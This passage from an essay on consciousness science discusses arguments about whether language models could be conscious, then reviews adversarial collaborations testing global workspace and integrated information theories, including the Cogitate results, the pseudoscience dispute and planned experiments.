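The argument is weakest where it uses the lookup table to refute a theory. Hoel holds that the table isn't conscious, whatever answers it gives. A theory that says the model is conscious and the table isn't would therefore be right about the table, and the experimenter would be wrong to infer consciousness from the table's answers. Hoel could reply that if the answers aren't evidence when the table gives them, we need an independent reason to trust them when the model does. That is a good reason not to believe a chatbot that says it is conscious, but a lack of evidence for consciousness doesn't show that the chatbot isn't conscious.

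Hoel must also assume that some testable theory of consciousness is true. Without that assumption, as Hoel acknowledges, the conclusion is only that no testable theory implies that language models are conscious. That would not rule out conscious language models, because a theory can be true even if nobody can test it.

Other researchers judge AI by the theories they already favour. Seth, Block and Tononi concluded in *Three reasons why AI is not conscious and perhaps never will be* (*Nature*, October 2026) that "silicon-based AI is unlikely to be or become conscious". They distinguished intelligence from consciousness, challenged the idea that the right computation is enough for consciousness, and drew on theories that make consciousness depend on what a system is made of. Tononi originated IIT, and Seth had already argued in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* that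 consciousness depends on our nature as living organisms. Fleming replied in *Unconscious by default?* (December 2026) that they define intelligence so broadly, as "doing, or performing functions", that anything an AI system does counts as intelligence and nothing it does could be evidence of consciousness. Fleming says researchers studying people have made progress by linking consciousness to functions they can test, such as monitoring one's own mind. Finding those functions in an AI system would matter to someone who thinks they make a state conscious, but someone who accepts IIT or Seth's view could agree that the system has them and still deny that it is conscious.

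In *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model*, Shiller, Duffy and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how much these commitments matter. They asked experts which of 206 indicators various systems have, then worked out what the answers imply on each of 13 views of consciousness. When they combined the views, they found that the evidence was against consciousness in the language models of 2024, but not decisively, and some of the individual views favoured it.

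## What experiments between rival theories have settled

An experiment can favour one theory over another only if the two predict different results, and until recently researchers ran few such experiments. Yaron and colleagues (2022), in *The ConTraSt database for analysing and comparing empirical studies*, collected 412 experiments, published between 2001 and 2019, whose findings researchers had interpreted using GNWT, IIT, recurrent processing theory or higher-order theory. Only 15% challenged a theory. About a third were designed to test a theory's predictions, and just 7% tested the predictions of more than one. In many of the others, researchers applied a theory afterwards to explain their results.

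### Why separate studies decided so little

Yaron and colleagues also trained a program to predict, from an experiment's methods alone, which theories the experiment would support. The program was right about 80% of the time, but predictions based only on how often each theory gets support would have been right 68% of the time.

The best predictor of which theory an experiment supported was whether it studied states of consciousness, such as being awake or under anaesthetic, or its contents, such as seeing a face. Of the experiments that supported IIT, 79% were about states. Contents were the subject of 97% of those that supported recurrent processing theory and 73% of those that supported GNWT. When Yaron and colleagues analysed state and content studies separately, the type of experiment no longer reliably predicted the outcome, though the recording technique still helped predict it slightly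 in content studies.

Cleeremans, in *Theory as adversarial collaboration*, therefore thinks the result needn't show bias, because the theories may be about different aspects of consciousness. A study of anaesthesia and a study of masked words can both be right. This explanation fits the findings on timing less well. Researchers testing GNWT, which predicts a late signal, found signs of consciousness about 340 milliseconds after a stimulus on average. Researchers testing recurrent processing theory, which predicts an earlier signal, found them at about 228 milliseconds. Different stimuli could account for some of this gap, but researchers also had a lot of freedom in how they measured timing. They placed the P3, a well-known brain wave, anywhere from 130 to 908 milliseconds after the stimulus.

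### A test that both camps agreed on

In an adversarial collaboration, supporters of rival theories agree in advance on an experiment and on what each theory predicts. The Templeton World Charity Foundation has funded five of these on consciousness. The first, known as Cogitate, compared GNWT with IIT. Dehaene, Tononi and other theorists helped design it. *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace* (Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues, 2023) describes the plan. Researchers with no stake in either theory collected and analysed the data.

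*Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) reports results from 256 people. The study used fMRI on 120 of them, which shows where blood flow changes but responds slowly. Another 102 had magnetoencephalography (MEG), which detects the brain's magnetic fields from outside the head and is fast but less precise about location. The other 34 were epilepsy patients who already had electrodes inside their skulls for medical reasons. Those electrodes give fast and precise recordings, but only from the places where surgeons put them.

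All participants did the same task, in which faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes appeared one at a time in the middle of a screen for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds, facing left, right or forward. In each block, they looked for two targets. The letters were irrelevant to the task when the targets were a particular face and a particular object, and the faces and objects were irrelevant in other blocks.

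All the pictures were easy to see. Most earlier experiments on the contents of consciousness had compared stimuli that people noticed with stimuli they missed. But people also remember and make decisions about the stimuli they notice, so this comparison mixes consciousness with memory and decision-making. Using only clear pictures avoids this problem and makes it harder for a theorist to blame a missing brain signal on a weak stimulus.

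| Question | GNWT's prediction | IIT's prediction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Where does the brain carry the content of the experience? | The prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, must carry it | The back of the brain carries it best, and the prefrontal cortex adds nothing |
| What happens while the picture stays on? | A burst of prefrontal activity when the picture appears and another when it goes, with silent storage in between | Activity at the back of the brain for as long as the picture lasts |
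| Which areas synchronise? | The prefrontal cortex and areas that respond to faces or objects, briefly | Those areas and the early visual areas, for as long as the picture lasts |

These predictions concern where each mechanism is in the brain. Nobody can calculate Φ for a human brain, and the idea of broadcasting doesn't by itself imply that the prefrontal cortex does it. Ferrante and colleagues acknowledge that a theorist could respond to a contrary result by keeping the theory and changing the predicted location.

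### What Cogitate found

To find out where the brain carries information about a picture, the researchers trained a program to tell faces from objects using recordings from blocks where these categories were irrelevant to the task, then tested it on blocks where they were relevant. The program was right more than 95% of the time with electrodes at the back of the brain, compared with 50% for guessing. It was right about 70% of the time with prefrontal electrodes, but only briefly. The results of this part matched both theories' predictions.

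The direction a face was pointing was harder for GNWT. The program could read it from the back of the brain about 95% of the time, where guessing would give 33%, but not from the prefrontal electrodes or the prefrontal fMRI data. MEG gave 35%, which could have leaked from other areas. The researchers measured the evidence with Bayes factors, which show how much better one hypothesis predicts the data than another. The electrode data favoured "no information about direction" by factors of 5.11 to 8.65. Someone who began with no view either way should then think that this hypothesis was between

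5.11 ÷ (1 + 5.11) ≈ 84% and 8.65 ÷ (1 + 8.65) ≈ 90%

likely to be true. Adding prefrontal recordings to those from the back of the brain didn't improve the program's guesses. IIT predicted this, but GNWT allows it too, since broadcasting information doesn't add to it.

IIT did better on duration. Only 25 of 657 electrodes at the back of the brain picked up activity that lasted as long as the picture did, but that was enough to pass the test the theorists had agreed on. Of the 53 electrodes that responded specially to faces, 8 showed sustained activity, while most showed only a short burst when the face appeared. Information about which way a face was pointing also faded after half a second, even when the face stayed on for longer.

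GNWT failed its main test here. Many of the 655 prefrontal electrodes responded when a picture appeared, but none showed the predicted pair of bursts. The method could detect such pairs, because it found them at ten electrodes in visual areas. A further search found one prefrontal electrode with two bursts, but they came earlier than GNWT predicted.

Neither theory passed the agreed test of synchrony. The early visual areas synchronised with areas that respond to faces or objects, but only briefly and at lower frequencies than IIT predicted. An additional analysis of whether signals grew and shrank together found brief links between the prefrontal cortex and both the face and object areas, at about the right time for GNWT. The links with early visual areas were again brief. But only 12 electrodes were in the early visual areas, compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex, so the recordings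 were less likely to detect the links IIT predicted than those GNWT predicted.

### How the two camps read the results

Supporters of GNWT emphasise the first burst. *GNW theoretical framework and the ‘Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace’* argues that Cogitate confirmed a prediction that could easily have failed, because visible pictures set off activity across the brain even when people didn't need them for their task. It adds that a study with only visible pictures couldn't test GNWT's central claims, which are about how conscious processing differs from unconscious processing. This complaint is reasonable, but it also weakens the positive result, because without unseen pictures for comparison, nobody can tell whether the burst reflects the experience of a picture or just the arrival of a new one.

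The missing second burst has led to a change in what GNWT predicts. For Cogitate, GNWT's supporters agreed that the end of a picture should cause ignition, since the person becomes conscious of a blank screen. Gibbons, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, say that this isn't a direct prediction of GNWT, because ignition should occur only if the person is aware that the picture has gone. They also say that the workspace actively maintains what someone is conscious of, whereas the prediction for Cogitate was that this information is stored silently. In slides for a lecture at the Collège de France (2026), Dehaene similarly says that ignition should last longer if the person needs to keep processing the information consciously.

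The revision about awareness makes sense, but the one about active maintenance may create a new problem. In Cogitate, prefrontal information about faces and objects faded quickly, even when the picture stayed on for a second and a half. If the workspace has to keep a picture active for as long as someone is conscious of it, either people stopped being conscious of the picture or something outside the prefrontal cortex maintained it. The second answer is compatible with GNWT, because the workspace includes other areas, but it gives the prefrontal cortex a smaller role than supporters have usually claimed.

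In their part of the study's discussion, proponents of IIT say the results support their view that the back of the brain is sufficient for consciousness and the prefrontal cortex is unnecessary. They attribute the missing synchrony to the small number of electrodes in early visual areas, and suggest that it may occur at lower frequencies than they had predicted. They also suggest that small eye movements after half a second could have shifted the picture to different neurons, which would make stable activity look unstable.

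The study showed that information about the pictures was easier to find at the back of the brain than in the prefrontal cortex. It couldn't show that the prefrontal cortex is unnecessary for consciousness, because every participant's prefrontal cortex was working normally throughout. Nor does the result rule out global neuronal workspace theory (GNWT), which claims that information becomes conscious when it is broadcast across the brain. The place where information is easiest to find need not be the place that broadcasts it.

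Ferrante and colleagues declined to name a winner and invited readers to weigh the evidence themselves.

### What the design takes from introspection

Cogitate avoided asking people to describe each picture, so that the brain activity involved in reporting wouldn't confuse the results. Its most important assumption about their experience was that a person who looks at a face for a second and a half experiences it for that long. Most people would say this about themselves, but nobody in the study had to say it. In a separate experiment, the researchers gave people a surprise memory test and confirmed that they had been conscious of the irrelevant pictures. Remembering a face shows that someone noticed it at some point, but not that the experience lasted until the face vanished.

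The duration test depends completely on the assumption that people experience a picture for as long as it stays on the screen. This seems safe for a clear picture in the middle of the screen, and safer than the belief that the edges of vision are sharp. But if experience of an unimportant picture fades after half a second, sustained activity at the back of the brain would track the picture on the screen rather than the experience, and IIT would have passed for the wrong reason. Blackmore would deny that there is always a fact about when the experience ended, and Fallon and Pitts, who both worked on Cogitate, have since questioned the idea of a stream of consciousness too.

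GNWT's explanation of the missing second burst works only if people often failed to notice that the picture had gone. To find out, researchers would have to ask them, and people who expect the question will start to watch for the picture to disappear. Asking people whether they feel their feet in their shoes raises the same difficulty, but here it arises on a scale of half a second.

The test of content also assumes that people experience the direction of every face they see. Ferrante and colleagues say the direction was clearly part of the experience. A defender of sparse experience could reply that someone looking for a particular object may see "a face" without experiencing which way it points, as she might see letters without seeing any particular letter. The missing prefrontal information would then not count against GNWT. But this reply is less convincing for a single picture in the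 middle of the screen than for twelve letters shown for a twentieth of a second, and GNWT's supporters accepted the test in advance.

### The dispute over pseudoscience

The Cogitate team presented its first results at a conference in New York in June 2023. On stage, Christof Koch, a supporter of IIT, gave Chalmers a bottle of Madeira to settle a bet from 1998. Nautilus' *Inside the Big Bet on Consciousness* (2025) recounts that Chalmers had bet science still wouldn't have located consciousness in the brain after 25 years.

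In September 2023, 124 researchers signed an open letter calling IIT pseudoscience. They objected to news reports that presented it as a leading theory that had passed a serious test. In 2025, Nature Neuroscience published a longer version of their case and a reply from Tononi, Koch and others. It also published a piece by Alex Gomez-Marin and Anil Seth, who wanted to move the argument beyond such labels.

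One of the critics' arguments was that Cogitate hadn't tested IIT's central claims, only some predictions about the brain that didn't follow from them and that other theories shared. Ferrante and colleagues largely agree about the facts, since they say the theory's mathematical core is difficult to test directly, but they say the same about GNWT. So if IIT is pseudoscience because experiments have tested only where it locates consciousness in the brain, GNWT is too.

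The critics also objected to IIT's implication that some simple arrangements of inactive logic gates, and perhaps clumps of brain cells grown in a dish, could be conscious. They worried about the consequences for ethical debates, including those over abortion and research on such tissue. No experiment has shown that these things aren't conscious, so this objection depends on how implausible the implication seems. An implausible implication is a reason to be careful about acting on the theory, but it doesn't make the theory unscientific.

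IIT's supporters also cite evidence from the cerebellum, dreamless sleep and a clinical test inspired by the theory, in which doctors send a magnetic pulse into a patient's brain and measure how complex the response is. The test seems to be a useful guide to whether unresponsive patients are conscious, but a good marker of consciousness needn't be consciousness itself. To get from a marker to consciousness itself, supporters rely on the theory's axioms, which they say people can verify in their own experience. The decisive step in the dispute therefore still depends on the critics' intuition about logic gates and the supporters' introspective judgement about experience in general.

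### Whether tests like this can reduce the number of theories

Oscar Ferrante told The New York Times (2025) that the field has so many theories that it doesn't need more. Kirkeby-Hinrup and colleagues (2025), in *Methodological issues in consciousness research*, doubt that the number will fall soon. They cite a review that found 29 theories in papers from a single decade, each with its own conception of consciousness. Researchers who disagree about what they are explaining will also disagree about what a result means. Merging two theories would add another to the total unless people stopped working on the original two.

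They also think adversarial collaborations are too slow and expensive to do the job alone. With two dozen theories there are

24 × 23 ÷ 2 = 276

possible pairs, and Cogitate took years to compare one of them. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who promoted the method, warned that "no one changes their mind". Kirkeby-Hinrup and colleagues add that nobody knows what evidence would make a given theorist do so.

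A 2023 experiment shows why it is difficult to decide between the rival theories. People did a task while a steady noise played in the background, and they could report the noise only when it stopped. Each side can explain this result as well as it can explain why people notice a refrigerator's hum only when it stops.

Experiments can narrow the options without theories having to merge, although Kirkeby-Hinrup and colleagues are persuasive about merging. Two researchers can define consciousness differently and still disagree about whether an electrode will record a burst when a picture disappears. Some of GNWT's supporters no longer stand by one of its predictions, though they may not have changed their minds about broadcasting. The 276 pairs of theories don't each need a separate experiment, because one experiment can test several theories if they share a prediction.

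Testing a prediction can't distinguish between theories that share it. Svet and Perera Molligoda Arachchige (2026) argue in *Beyond Cortical Signatures* that Cogitate tested classes of prediction rather than individual theories. Cogitate found no information about direction in the prefrontal cortex, which also counts against higher-order theories that say this region supplies visual content, but not against those that say it only makes content elsewhere conscious. Sustained activity at the back of the brain fits recurrent processing theory about as well as it fits IIT.

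Svet and Perera Molligoda Arachchige also looked for things that researchers could measure but haven't. Almost none of the 57 experiments in their sample used pleasant or unpleasant contents; even on their most generous count, only 6 did. This gap is striking because philosophers so often use pain as their example. But Svet and Perera Molligoda Arachchige point out that filling it won't decide between theories that don't address pleasantness. Researchers first need to work out what each theory implies, then measure something on which the theories' predictions differ.

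The neuroscientists Melvyn Goodale and Adrian Owen, who had both signed the letter against IIT, would rather researchers spent less time on grand theories of consciousness. According to *Are grand theories of consciousness a load of cobblers?* (Highfield, 2026), they wrote in Neuron that October that grand theorists follow "folk intuitions" and that the theories' core claims are often too vague or flexible to fail decisively. When a result goes against a theory, they say, "predictions quietly evolve". GNWT's prediction of a second burst looks like an example, except that the theory's supporters revised it in print, where anyone can compare the two versions.

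Goodale and Owen's alternative is careful experiments on practical questions. Owen's team asked a woman in a vegetative state, who showed no outward sign of awareness, to imagine playing tennis or walking around her home. Her brain responded as healthy volunteers' brains did. Some later patients used these tasks to answer yes-or-no questions. Goodale and Owen say no grand theory led to this discovery.

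This case is a good example of progress made without a theory, though it still relied on an intuition. Doctors believe the woman was conscious because they assume that someone who can follow an instruction to imagine tennis must be aware of it. Nearly everyone accepts this assumption, including supporters of most theories. But it doesn't help when a patient's brain shows no response, because she may be conscious but unable to understand the instruction or keep it in mind. Doctors then need to know what consciousness depends on, which the theories try to explain.

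Anil Seth, whom Highfield also cites, thinks Cogitate was worthwhile because it made the theories more precise. Its results also made it harder to claim that the prefrontal cortex broadcasts everything a person sees, or that gamma-band synchrony in the visual areas lasts as long as an experience does. Supporters of these claims could once just cite supporting studies, but now they also have to explain why a large study designed with their side's help didn't find what they predicted. It is still unclear whether a failed prediction will ever be central enough to make supporters give up their theory.

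### Experiments under way

INTREPID, another of the five collaborations, compares IIT with two other theories. One, based on a framework called active inference, holds that what someone is conscious of can change only if she actively samples the world, for instance by moving her eyes or shifting her attention. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness* (Robinson, Corcoran and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that uses an illusion in which a still spot seems to vanish while a pattern moves around it. Once it vanishes, people either look towards the spot or keep their eyes still while a computer moves the display to give the eye the same input. The theory predicts that the spot will reappear sooner for people who look. When the plan was published in December 2025, the team was still collecting data.

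The spot never leaves the screen, so only the participants can report when they stop seeing it. They could press the button later in one condition because they were more cautious, not because their perception changed later. The team plans to record pupil size and heart rate to check for differences in arousal, but these measures might not reveal a difference in caution.

INTREPID's researchers will combine all their experiments and take account of how confident each side was. Suppose active inference's supporters give a 90% chance that looking brings the spot back sooner, and IIT's supporters give 60%. If it does, the evidence favours active inference by only

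0.9 ÷ 0.6 = 1.5,

but if it doesn't, the ratio is

0.1 ÷ 0.4 = 0.25,

which favours IIT by four to one. A theory that commits itself firmly risks more than it stands to gain here, so the fair way to compare the theories is over several experiments, including some on which IIT has more at stake. One of these, which *Protocol for investigating the warping of spatial experience across the blind spot* describes, tests whether connections between neurons distort the space a person experiences even where the neurons are inactive. This is closer to the core of IIT than a prediction about the back of the brain, because IIT says that experience depends on a system's structure as well as its activity.

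Gibbons and colleagues plan to repeat much of Cogitate in macaques and mice, where they can record from individual neurons and interfere with the prefrontal cortex. They will stimulate it electrically in macaques and silence it with light in mice, then test how accurately they can tell from activity in other areas what the animal is looking at. GNWT passes if the interference changes this accuracy in the macaques' parietal cortex and lowers it in the mice's. IIT passes if accuracy outside the prefrontal cortex stays above chance. Both could therefore pass if silencing the prefrontal cortex lowered accuracy elsewhere without reducing it to chance.

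Even a clear result would leave open the hardest question, which is whether the animals consciously saw the pictures. Gibbons and colleagues assume that they do, because the pictures are conspicuous and nothing competes with them. That assumption is reasonable while the brain is working normally, but it can't be extended to a mouse whose prefrontal cortex has just been silenced. If the mouse's visual areas still carried information about the picture, a supporter of IIT could say that the mouse still consciously saw it, while a supporter of GNWT could say that the mouse was no longer conscious of it.
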